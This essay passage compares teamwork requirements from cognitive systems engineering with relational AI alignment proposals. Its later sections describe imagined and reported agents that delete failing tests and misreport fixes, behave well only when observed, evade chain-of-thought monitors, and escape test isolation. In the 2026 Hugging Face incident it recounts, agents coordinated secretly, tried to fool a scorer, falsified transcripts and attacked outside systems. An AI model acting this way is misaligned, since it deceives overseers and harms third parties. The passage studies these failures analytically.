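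The scientists kept their notes, definitions and specifications in a store that both people and agents could read. They also had the agent question them one point at a time before it began an analysis. Three team members each gave a different answer to one of its questions, having not realised that they disagreed. Here the agent started the repair, which the models in the earlier studies seldom did. But when the team discussed such a question around the screen, the reasons for their decision often weren't recorded in the store, so whoever took over the work later could see what the agent had produced but not why.

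Lindley and colleagues' own workspace had the opposite problem. It contained goals, instructions and the transcripts of 186 meetings, and the agents consulted the written goals first. The team's intentions changed as the work went on, while the files often stayed the same. A goal written for one meeting is only a record once the meeting is over, but an agent that finds the file a month later may still treat it as an instruction.

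In Clark's terms, the agents had an extensive record of the events so far but a poor grasp of the current state. More storage doesn't help with this, because someone still has to decide which entries are still true. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others in which giving agents context files raised the agents' running costs without generally improving their success. Lindley's group proposes that systems prompt people to check a plan or goal before an action that would be hard to undo. The proposal fits their three cases, but they based it on those cases and nobody has tested it yet. Two of the five researchers also wrote the puzzle study, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

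### Fluency and the ladder

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still say the main problem is that users believe in common ground that isn't there, because language models write as people do when they have understood. Poelitz and colleagues take this worry seriously, noting that a model may repeat a person's wording simply because the words are already in the conversation, which requires no shared plan or goal.

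The sceptic is right about acknowledgements. In their 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues found that models produced too many. The researchers thought this gave users a false sense of being understood. Their 2023 study had found too few, probably because it counted only messages that contained nothing but an acknowledgement, and models rarely write messages that short.

An acknowledgement is informative only if the listener is less likely to give it after a misunderstanding. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person understands 80% of instructions and says "got it" after 95% of those he understands and 30% of those he doesn't. Hearing "got it" then raises the probability that he understood to about 93%. If a model also understands 80% of instructions but says "got it" after 99% of those it understands and 96% of those it doesn't, the probability stays at about 80%, and the user learns almost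 nothing from the reply, however polite and fluent it is.

The ladder doesn't support the stronger claim that a machine can never share common ground, because each rung requires evidence that a model can supply. When a model picks the right tile out of 24 from a vague description, it gives the same kind of evidence that a human Worker would. A person's fluent reply can also mislead, as the first officer's "No" completely misled the captain. The ladder can't settle whether a model understands in the way a person does, and Shaikh and colleagues say explicitly that their use of the word "grounding" doesn't imply that it does.

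But the ladder covers only one message at a time, and common ground has to last. The model that rotated the tile when told to had passed every rung for that instruction, yet it did not apply the correction in the next puzzle. Better evidence of common ground would be a later action that depends on the correction and is taken without a reminder.

Users can also leave misunderstandings uncorrected. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to a machine rather than a person. Users may not bother because they expect little from the machine, or they may miss the misunderstanding because the machine's fluency has impressed them.

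## How the requirements compare with relational criteria for AI alignment

Common ground belongs to partners jointly. Since about 2024, several groups of researchers have made a similar claim about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. In their view, known as relational alignment, alignment belongs to the continuing relation between people and an AI system, not to the system alone. Some add that people must adapt too, which makes alignment bidirectional. Their criteria resemble the four requirements for joint activity, and one, mutual predictability, has the same name.

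### Aligning a system or a relation

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates the question of what people are trying to align from the question of what properties it should have. On the simplest definition it discusses, called task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want. This definition treats the AI system as the thing to be aligned, and people matter only as the source of the request. The meaning of "want" is still open to dispute, as the Strasbourg crash showed when the autopilot followed the crew's setting rather than their intention.

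Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argued that alignment should also account for how people change as they use AI. They selected 411 papers from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024, and thirteen researchers coded the selected papers. Most of this work treated alignment as a fixed, one-way process in which developers find out what people value and shape the AI to match. But in one study that Shen and colleagues cite, an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, so the next assistant had to meet different needs.

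Shen and colleagues therefore describe two directions of alignment. In the first, developers find out which values matter, let people specify them and build them into the AI. They chose human values as the aim, rather than instructions or intentions, because instructions leave too much out and people can intend harm. In the second, people learn how AI works, examine its output critically, adjust their trust to its record and learn to work with it as an assistant, partner or tutor. Societies also adapt, for example through regulation.

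They originally called the second direction "aligning humans to AI", which sounds as if people should give way to the machine. The definition in their 2025 revision uses "with" instead of "to" and now says that this direction supports human agency. This mainly changes the emphasis, since the 2024 text already called for people to identify and stop risky AI behaviour.

Shen and colleagues also found that researchers had paid too little attention to adjusting AI interactively while people use it, and that they had evaluated AI automatically much more often than with people. By then, cognitive systems engineers had been studying people and machines at work for forty years.

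### Li and Song's simulated partners

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) turned the bidirectional view into an algorithm and tested it on a navigation game. An AI must reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid but sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number of steps. The pair loses one point for each step, five for each collision and a small amount for each word, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An attempt ends after 80 steps.

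The partner is a simulated human, a neural network that sometimes garbles its messages. Training changes both networks, and a penalty limits how far each may move from its starting behaviour:

penalty = λ × max(0, D − τ)

D measures the difference between a partner's present and original behaviour, τ is the amount of change allowed without penalty, and λ is the penalty for exceeding that limit. The penalty rises while the partner is over the limit and falls while it is under. The AI and the simulated human each have their own limit.

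Pairs trained this way reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. They also needed fewer steps, 53.8 on average instead of 59.7. But the baseline also lacked the parts that developed a shared code and matched the partners' internal representations, along with a third network that advised the simulated human. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Li and Song also report a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6% against 27.2%, but a gap is unsurprising because one partner in the baseline could not adapt.

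There is a more serious problem in the appendix. Li and Song tested 15 variants of their system, each with a part or setting changed, and these succeeded in only 3% to 16% of attempts. Two variants changed the same setting in opposite directions and both reached 16%, while the main system, whose setting was presumably between theirs, reached 85.5%. Li and Song do not explain the gap. The variants' success rates are all multiples of one in 32, which suggests that each variant was tested on far fewer than the 500 attempts the appendix describes. The experiment used only simulated people, and until someone reconciles these figures, it is weak evidence that mutual adaptation helps even them.

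### Two proposals from 2026

*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) also deals with people and AI working on a task, but divides alignment into three levels. Contextual alignment means that the partners' intentions lie within a shared context and that each can understand the other's. Radial alignment means that they agree on what counts as progress towards finishing the task. Angular alignment concerns which path they take. For example, a person and an AI writing a grant application lack contextual alignment if the AI thinks "the proposal" means last year's document. They lack radial alignment if the person wants to rethink the project while the AI keeps polishing the text, and differ in angular alignment if one would start with the budget and the other with the summary.

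Distinguishing the levels is useful because problems at different levels need different repairs. For example, explaining what "the proposal" means will not help if the disagreement is about whether to rethink the project.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) is about relationships that may have no task. An AI companion that remembers its user, mirrors her emotions and keeps a consistent personality can create attachment over weeks and months. The paper argues that current training methods miss this because they judge individual replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Constitutional AI relies on written principles. The proposed framework, Relate, takes the relationship as the unit of ethics. A thousand replies may each be kind and harmless but together leave the user less willing to see her friends.

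It also rejects a clear division between an AI to be aligned and a person whose preferences define alignment. Over a long relationship, the user's input shapes the system's behaviour, but the interaction also shapes the user's identity. This is a harder problem than the one Shen and colleagues describe, because the AI may have helped form the preferences by which the user judges it. A developer can therefore no longer treat the user's satisfaction as an independent check on the AI.

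### Requirements and criteria side by side

| Team-player requirement | Relational criterion | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Both sides keep adapting (Shen and colleagues; Li and Song) | Partial | Both expect continuing adjustment, but neither definition of alignment includes a duty to signal before dropping out |
| Mutual predictability | Mutual predictability (Li and Song) | Same idea | Each partner's actions should be foreseeable |
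| Directability | Real-time correction and steering by users (Shen and colleagues) | Same idea | People can change what the AI does while they use it |
| Directability | Bidirectional steerability (Li and Song) | Partial | It measures sensitivity to a change, whether or not anyone wanted the change |
| Common ground | Contextual alignment (*Alignment-Process-Outcome*) | Same idea | Partners must understand each other's intentions in a shared context |
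| Common ground | Compatible internal representations (Li and Song) | Partial | Similar representations do not show that a partner received or understood a message |
| None | AI does what people morally ought to do (Shen and colleagues) | No match | The requirements do not judge whether a team's goal is good |
| None | The long-term course of a relationship (*Alignment Is Not Enough*) | No match | The requirements do not cover attachment or changes in a person's identity |

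Even where the idea is the same, the measure can miss part of it. Li and Song train separate models to predict each partner's actions, then average the results on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. If the AI scores 1 and the simulated human 0.4, the pair gets 0.7. Reversing the figures would give the same average, so it doesn't show whether the operator can't predict the machine or the machine can't predict the operator, which are very different problems. And because outside models make the predictions, a high score shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the partner has learned it. Pilots, for example, had trouble predicting flight computers that followed their rules perfectly.

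Steerability has a similar weakness. Li and Song slightly disturb the communication between partners and measure how much the pair's success changes. A pair that starts failing after a small disturbance could score as highly steerable, although nobody could usefully direct it.

### Influence or resemblance

The matches could mean that alignment researchers borrowed from the earlier work, or that two groups reached similar ideas separately. Li and Song's reference list favours the second explanation, because none of its 79 works is by Gary Klein, Woods, Bradshaw or Hollnagel (the only Klein listed is Dan Klein). Both accounts do draw on Herbert Clark's *Using Language*. Gary Klein and colleagues took much of their theory from it, and Li and Song cite it for the table of conventions their simulated human uses to communicate.

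Li and Song may have been influenced by work they do not cite. They developed their ideas in dialogue with Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and two of these models helped draft the paper. A language model can suggest a phrase from its training data without identifying the source. Li and Song may have picked up "mutual predictability" this way, although the phrase combines two ordinary words and could also have arisen by chance.

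The central claims in the other proposals come from other sources. Shen and colleagues trace alignment to Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with, and quote Dautenhahn and colleagues on how technology changes its users. Papers from 2004 and 2005 were too old for their review, whether or not Shen and colleagues had read them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* supports its claim that people and AI shape each other by citing Sherry Turkle, who studies how technology affects people's sense of themselves, and the philosopher Karen Barad.

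The earlier work's direct influence is easy to find in research on measurement. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based a questionnaire on the theory of joint activity, citing the 2005 chapter by Klein and colleagues and a 2017 chapter by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson. They also cite a 2025 paper by Kirk and colleagues on why human-AI relationships need "socioaffective alignment". So some researchers read both literatures, but a connection made afterwards does not show that the earlier work gave rise to relational alignment.

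### Good teamwork for bad ends

One can still claim that the requirements foreshadowed the relational criteria, since an earlier idea can foreshadow a later one without causing it. The most damaging objection is that coordination is not agreement on values. Two burglars can meet all four requirements if they have agreed to work together, they know each other's habits, the lookout can redirect the safe-breaker by radio, and both know what two taps on the window mean. Better coordination would make them more effective at burglary without changing their values.

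The Basic Compact requires the parties to align their goals to some degree, but only with one another, and the householder is not a party. Shen and colleagues include such people by defining "humans" to cover those who never use an AI but may be affected by it. Where groups disagree about values, they suggest social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views fairly, as a possible solution.

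Not every bidirectional account has this advantage over the older work. In Li and Song's study, a pair earns 50 points for reaching a square, whatever the square represents. They say that mutual adaptation improved safety, but their safety measure combines success, collisions and calibration on unfamiliar maps. A pair with a harmful goal would also score well if it could work in unfamiliar places.

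The objection therefore rules out any claim that the requirements anticipated alignment as a whole, but not the narrower claim that they anticipated relational accounts of how people and AI should interact.

### Who has to adapt

Bidirectional accounts require people to adapt, and Klein and colleagues also expected some adaptation from people, since they worried that machines that keep changing would discourage it. They did write in their 2004 list of ten challenges that agents "must conform to the operators' needs", but that sentence comes from the challenge about limiting the effort of coordination, where they were objecting to machines that shift work onto people.

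Most of what Shen and colleagues ask of people is also compatible with the earlier work. For example, they ask people to learn what a machine can do and when to distrust it, as pilots do in training. The two approaches differ on who should do the work when either the person or the machine could. When people in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study adopted the model's numbers for the tiles, a measure such as Li and Song's "protocol convergence", which rewards partners for settling on a shared code, would probably have counted this as a success. Klein and colleagues would object that the machine had shifted work onto its users.

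The conflict with Li and Song is more fundamental, because their training procedure adjusts the human to improve the score. One can do that to a network, but a real person would have to agree to it. Their budget limits how much the human changes but doesn't measure whether the change is good. Learning to read a map might use up a large budget, while becoming slightly less willing to object might use almost none. Li and Song acknowledge that their approach raises ethical questions about AI shaping human behaviour that technical limits alone cannot answer.

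### Long relationships

The earlier work also focused on bounded tasks. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a joint activity can last for years, but their main cases come from flights, operations and military exercises, where people know roughly what they are trying to finish.

An AI companion could meet all four requirements and still harm its user. It might behave predictably, accept every correction, remember everything she has told it and give her a month's notice before the company closes the service. By then she may have given up other friendships for it. More common ground could make the harm worse, since the companion's memory is part of what creates the attachment. The requirements don't address this harm because they cover only whether partners can work together, not whether the partnership is good for them.

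This objection succeeds, but the evidence for the newer relational accounts is no better on long-term effects. Li and Song say that these effects remain unexplored, and their partners spent at most 80 steps on each attempt. Relational accounts have identified a problem that the older requirements miss, but they have not yet shown how to tell a healthy long relationship from a harmful one.

### Measuring cooperation by asking people

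One way to test such criteria is to ask people about their partners. Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires for this, both answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a single period of work. Its 14 items, reduced from an initial 15, are based on eight qualities that Bradshaw and colleagues wanted in an agent, including observability, reliability and directability. People rate, for example, whether the agent kept them informed about its actions, whether they could predict its reactions and whether they could influence how it proceeded.

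The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items and is meant mainly for repeated cooperation. Three items are about the team as a whole ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the person's own contribution, and three are about the partner's. Both scales also have versions for human partners.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies:

- 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on limited hints.
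- 182 people recruited online checked facts in articles with four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. One version simplified the text without being asked, and another failed to help with the facts at all.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated the Tesla trip planner. They completed only the cooperativity scale, because the planner has too little agency to be a teammate.

The students played two games with each of three partners. One was another person, one was a program with rules derived from human play, and one had learned the game by playing with the rule-based program. Their average ratings were:

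| Partner | Cooperativity | Team | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Self-taught program | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

The scales clearly separated the two programs. The difference between the person and the rule-based program was much smaller, and for the teaming scale as a whole it was not statistically significant. Before asking for the ratings, Attig and colleagues told the students what kind of partner they had played with, so that difference may partly reflect what people think of machines in general, but this can't explain the gap between the two programs.

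The cooperativity items agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.93), as did the three items about the team (0.91). The items about a person's own contribution agreed less closely (0.55). This may be because students gave themselves nearly the same high rating whoever they played with (see the table). They may have done so out of vanity, or because the game forces everyone to cooperate.

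Ratings of cooperativity also correlated with ratings of the partner's competence, at 0.74 on average. Some overlap is reasonable, since an incompetent partner is not much help. But people may also rate an AI highly on everything else because they find it clever. All the ratings came from the same session, which can inflate such correlations.

The items that performed worst are the most interesting for alignment. Attig and colleagues dropped the one that asked whether the partner could recognise that "we had different approaches to achieving the goal". Two others, about whether each partner had put its own goals aside for the other, also worked badly in Hanabi, they suggest because the game gives both players the same goal. These items come closest to the Basic Compact's requirement that partners relax their own goals, but people have nothing to rate when those goals cannot conflict. Testing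 the items would require a task in which the person's and the AI's goals can differ.

Attig and colleagues have not yet checked the scales against task performance, and people's impressions can be a poor guide to performance. The students in Johnson and colleagues' block game clearly preferred one version of their partner, although the versions did not differ significantly in speed. Partners also cannot report a misunderstanding that neither has noticed. The captain and first officer in the fuel-leak simulation might have rated their communication highly before they watched the recording.

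A better test would combine ratings with observations of behaviour. Researchers could ask people to predict the AI's next action, change a request halfway through a task, and see whether the AI applies an earlier correction without a reminder. For long relationships, they would also need to follow the same people for months and ask those around them what had changed. Even then, a partner's ratings could not reveal an aim the AI had not disclosed.

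## What the requirements assumed about the machine's goals

Klein, Woods and their colleagues overlooked undisclosed aims, but their texts don't support the explanation that they thought machines had no goals. In 1983 Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system partly by its pursuit of goals. Two years later Woods wrote that such a system "is goal directed" and that advances in computing had made artificial ones far more feasible.

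In the 2004 chapter, Klein and colleagues go further. As part of the Basic Compact, they expect an agent to accept the joint goals and to signal if it is "unable or unwilling" to take part. An agent that can accept a goal can presumably also refuse one, even when it is working properly. Klein and colleagues also mention malicious agents, and expected externally enforced policies to bind malicious and well-behaved agents equally firmly.

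The texts don't cover where a machine's goals come from. A delegated goal is one that people gave the machine and can read and change. A machine has a goal of its own if its behaviour shows an aim that no person set or approved, whether or not the machine is conscious. A flight computer that levels off at 10,000 feet is pursuing a delegated goal, because the pilot entered the altitude and can change it. Klein and colleagues don't explain what would make an agent malicious. In 2004 the most likely cause was a malicious programmer, in which case the goal was still a person's. Clancey came closest to the question of machines' own goals when he denied that they could have a "personal project", but he was asking whether machines could collaborate, not whether they might pursue something nobody wanted.

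### Goal negotiation

Goal negotiation, the seventh of the ten challenges, best shows how Klein and colleagues pictured a machine's goals. Partners need it mainly when the situation changes and the team has to adapt. The group held that an agent must then state its current goals and those it could adopt instead, and show its operator what a change would lead to.

Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a hospital pharmacy, and the manager has told it to deliver 40 parcels by six o'clock with one van. At three, a bridge closes, and the agent reports that one van can no longer deliver everything in time. It offers to deliver all 40 by six with a second van, for an extra £90, or 33 by six and the rest by eight. The manager asks which seven would be late and finds that one contains insulin. She tells the agent to deliver all the medicines by six and leave the office supplies until tomorrow, a goal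 it hadn't offered. The agent checks that this is possible, tells her the change will delay tomorrow's first round by half an hour, and adopts the new goal.

Most planning software of the time could not have done this. It took in a set of goals and produced a plan as if it would cover every situation. Klein and colleagues wanted planning to be incremental and "forever tentative". Their best example was the Collaboration Management Agent, a program by James Allen and his co-workers for mixed teams of people and robots. It followed the progress of the team's plan, looked for failures that were becoming more likely and judged whether proposed changes would work. It could also reassign agents or find a more capable one to replan. Since each agent would have completed a different part of the old plan, the agents had to keep negotiating while they worked. Klein and colleagues call the program a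 good initial example but don't say in the chapter how well it performed.

"Negotiation" overstates what the agent can do. The same passage calls for agents to be "readily re-programmable", and anyone the other side can reprogram has very little to bargain with. When Clancey's biologist and geologist wanted the same rock, the geologist could keep it, but the pharmacy agent supplies facts and options and the manager decides. This arrangement is sensible if all the agent's goals are delegated, since the agent then has no interests to defend.

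### Three unstated premises

The four requirements protect people only if three further things are true:

- People supply the machine's goals.
- People can read those goals and change them.
- The machine's signals about its status and intentions are sincere.

This is a reconstruction, and it fits some of the premises better than others. Klein and colleagues demanded that designers make it possible for people to read and change an agent's goals, and they assumed that designers could meet this demand. In a program written by hand, the goal is in a line of code or a field on a screen, and the designer only has to display it, but a model that learned its behaviour in training has no such field.

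The assumption that people supply the goals seems to have been common across the field. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that earlier AI systems kept the same objectives unless somebody deliberately changed them, and that research on human-AI teams relied on this. They think newer agents' objectives can shift between sessions through model updates, new instructions, wider access to tools or stored memories. The paper is a commentary and reports no experiments. Many of the changes it lists come from developers, so an agent's goals may be delegated by people and still be unknown to its user.

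Of all their premises, Klein and colleagues came least close to stating that the machine's signals are sincere. They complain of machines that signal too little, too late or too obscurely, as when the flight computer dropped a pilot's altitude limits. None of their examples involves a machine that gives a false signal because doing so serves its goal. The panel light at Three Mile Island gave a wrong signal, but not an insincere one. A report is insincere in the relevant sense if the system had the information for a true report but gave a false one that helped it reach its goal.

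### Four imagined agents

To find out which premise matters most, one can imagine agents that each break only one.

An agent that runs a laboratory's computers might start reserving spare computing time without being asked to. If it lists this goal whenever someone asks about its goals and drops it on request, it violates only the assumption that people supply the goals.

A roster program has learned to schedule nurses from ten years of a hospital's old rosters. People supplied its goal by choosing the examples, but nobody can say exactly what goal it learned, and nobody can change that goal without retraining the program. The program accurately announces what it will do next.

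People give a coding agent the goal of making software pass its tests, and they can replace that goal at any time. But the agent sometimes deletes a failing test and reports that it has fixed the fault. This violates only the assumption that the machine is sincere.

An exam-minded agent keeps to its limits when it detects signs of being checked, and otherwise ignores those limits when they get in the way. This is also insincere, because people normally take a partner's good conduct under observation as a sign of how that partner will behave later.

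| Agent | Basic Compact | Mutual predictability | Directability | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding agent | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Roster program | It can give notice, but nobody can check that its goal fits theirs | Holds in familiar conditions | People can correct a roster but not the goal behind it | Covers its plans but not their purpose |
| Coding agent | Fails, since its notices are worthless | Fails wherever people rely on its reports | Works, but people don't know when to use it | Fails |
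| Exam-minded agent | Holds under observation | Holds under observation | Holds under observation | Appears to hold |

The hoarding agent has a goal of its own and still passes every test, so having such a goal is not enough to defeat the requirements. Klein and colleagues built the Basic Compact for parties with their own aims, such as Alice, who would rather have driven home by the shorter route. The compact can handle a machine with such an aim if the machine discloses it and gives it up on request. Goal negotiation would then be a real negotiation, because the machine would also have a goal of its own.

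The roster program is harder to work with. If it gives a nurse four night shifts in a row, the ward manager can move one, but the same thing happens next month. Ten years of ordinary rosters may not help the manager predict what the program will do in an epidemic, when half the staff are ill.

The coding agent's case is worse than a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown between honest partners, such as the captain and first officer with the fuel leak, because the agent deceived its user. The usual advice to look for evidence high on the joint action ladder doesn't help her, because the agent has faked exactly that evidence, a program that passes its tests. She needs evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a copy of the tests that it can't edit.

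With the exam-minded agent, more testing makes people more confident in a wrong estimate of how often it breaks limits. Suppose it breaks a limit in 0.1% of tasks when it detects a check and in 10% when it doesn't. A thousand obvious checks will turn up about one breach, and ten thousand will only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely. Hidden checks are better, but if the agent recognises 90% of them, they will show breaches in about 1.1% of tasks, roughly a ninth of the 10% rate in unobserved work.

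### Covert behaviour in tests

Researchers have since found less extreme versions of the last two agents. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against such actions before it acted. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test.

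The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. They had designed the tests to provoke covert behaviour, so 13% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

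The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. In six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators based their claims about what an agent believed or realised on the text the model produced as it worked.

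The written instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness, but this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

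Agents soon found a way to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they worked for days on ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually look at transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

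At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified the record of some of their actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and whenever agents gave a reason for manipulating transcripts, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people. But people would also have relied on those transcripts, so the distinction matters less than it might seem.

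The agents were good team players with one another. They assigned work, set up mailboxes, and agreed on words for holding or vetoing an action. Later they added signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Coordination sometimes failed, as when agents ignored requests to pause. Still, the episode resembles the example of the two burglars, who meet every requirement for joint activity while robbing a house.

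Directability also has a gap, because it requires that an agent be easy to redirect but doesn't specify who may redirect it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that its task didn't cover this. Another agent, which had no right to redirect it, then posted a signal to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

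Some agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it.

An unusual weakness of these findings is that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to get through so much material. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Much like Bainbridge's operators, they were supervising a machine whose work they could not fully check.

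### The Astra models

OpenAI mainly reads an agent's intentions through chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another program checks the reasoning a model writes while it works. The company did not run its monitors on the July evaluations. It says its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's next model was harder to monitor. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the published description of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded, largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, that models of this class could do so under adversarial conditions. It had seen no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its alignment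 tests overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result weakens the premise that people can read a machine's goals, but it doesn't establish that Astra's ordinary reasoning is insincere.

Astra did worse on one kind of behaviour in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute put models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests, in none. Astra sometimes continued after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some cases it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was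 out of scope, then excused the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Both comparisons can be right, since a model may break fewer rules in general and still attack more often in this kind of exercise.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and telling users about its work. The article gives no rates, so outsiders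 can't tell how large the problem was.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent that keeps trying, but one that never concludes it can't do the job will never give the notice that the Basic Compact requires.

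Another incident, on 20 September, shows how much directability depends on speed. An agent in training, which OpenAI had meant to keep offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent can do a great deal in that time. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the relevant activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. Mint doesn't say how severe OpenAI judged this alert to be.

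### Goals of its own, bad goals or weak walls

One explanation of the July attack is that the agents had acquired goals of their own. Some stopped reasoning about their assigned tasks and sought access and credentials to benefit what they called the swarm. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. Nobody had set or approved these aims. If this explanation is right, the premise that people supply the goals is false.

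But an aim can also be a means to a delegated goal, and much of the evidence suggests that this one was. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had impossible tasks or expected the scorer to disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues describe an influential agent that hoped the attack would give it access to the software it had to exploit. When other agents found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest, which an agent with a lasting desire to break into Hugging Face would not have done so easily.

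On this reading, the imagined hoarding agent suggests that all four requirements can still work if a machine discloses its aims and accepts correction. If the machine hides its aims, people can depend only on limits enforced from outside the machine and on evidence it can't alter.

Another explanation is that people had delegated a bad goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The later investigation showed that the first claim was wrong, because the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. The second claim is better supported. OpenAI found that probing for hidden files and the limits of its tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. The written goal was to use a particular weakness,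 but training may have taught the model to get a passing score by any available means.

If so, people supplied the goal but could not read what they had supplied, as with the roster program. The premise that goals are readable would then be false, but the requirements would still hold, and two of them would become more urgent. An agent with an impossible task should say that it can't continue, as the Basic Compact demands, and should propose another goal. OpenAI now says that it rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is much the same as what Klein and colleagues asked for in 2004.

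The third explanation is poor containment. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were escaping their test environments. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Containment does not account for all of that reduction, because instructions also affect what a model tries to do.

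This explanation doesn't reject any of the three premises, but it implies that people shouldn't rely on them for safety. It also implies that the four requirements are adequate for work inside a secure boundary. Klein and colleagues further assumed that the boundary would be secure. They argued that malicious agents could not exempt themselves from external policies, which is true only if the agents can't break the software that enforces those policies. The July agents found previously unknown flaws in the controls around them.

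Poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, so it can't replace the other two explanations. For July, a badly learned goal combined with weak containment accounts for most of what the investigators found, including the concentration on unsolved tasks. The simulated attacks by Astra fit this account less well, because the published results don't indicate that those exercises were impossible.

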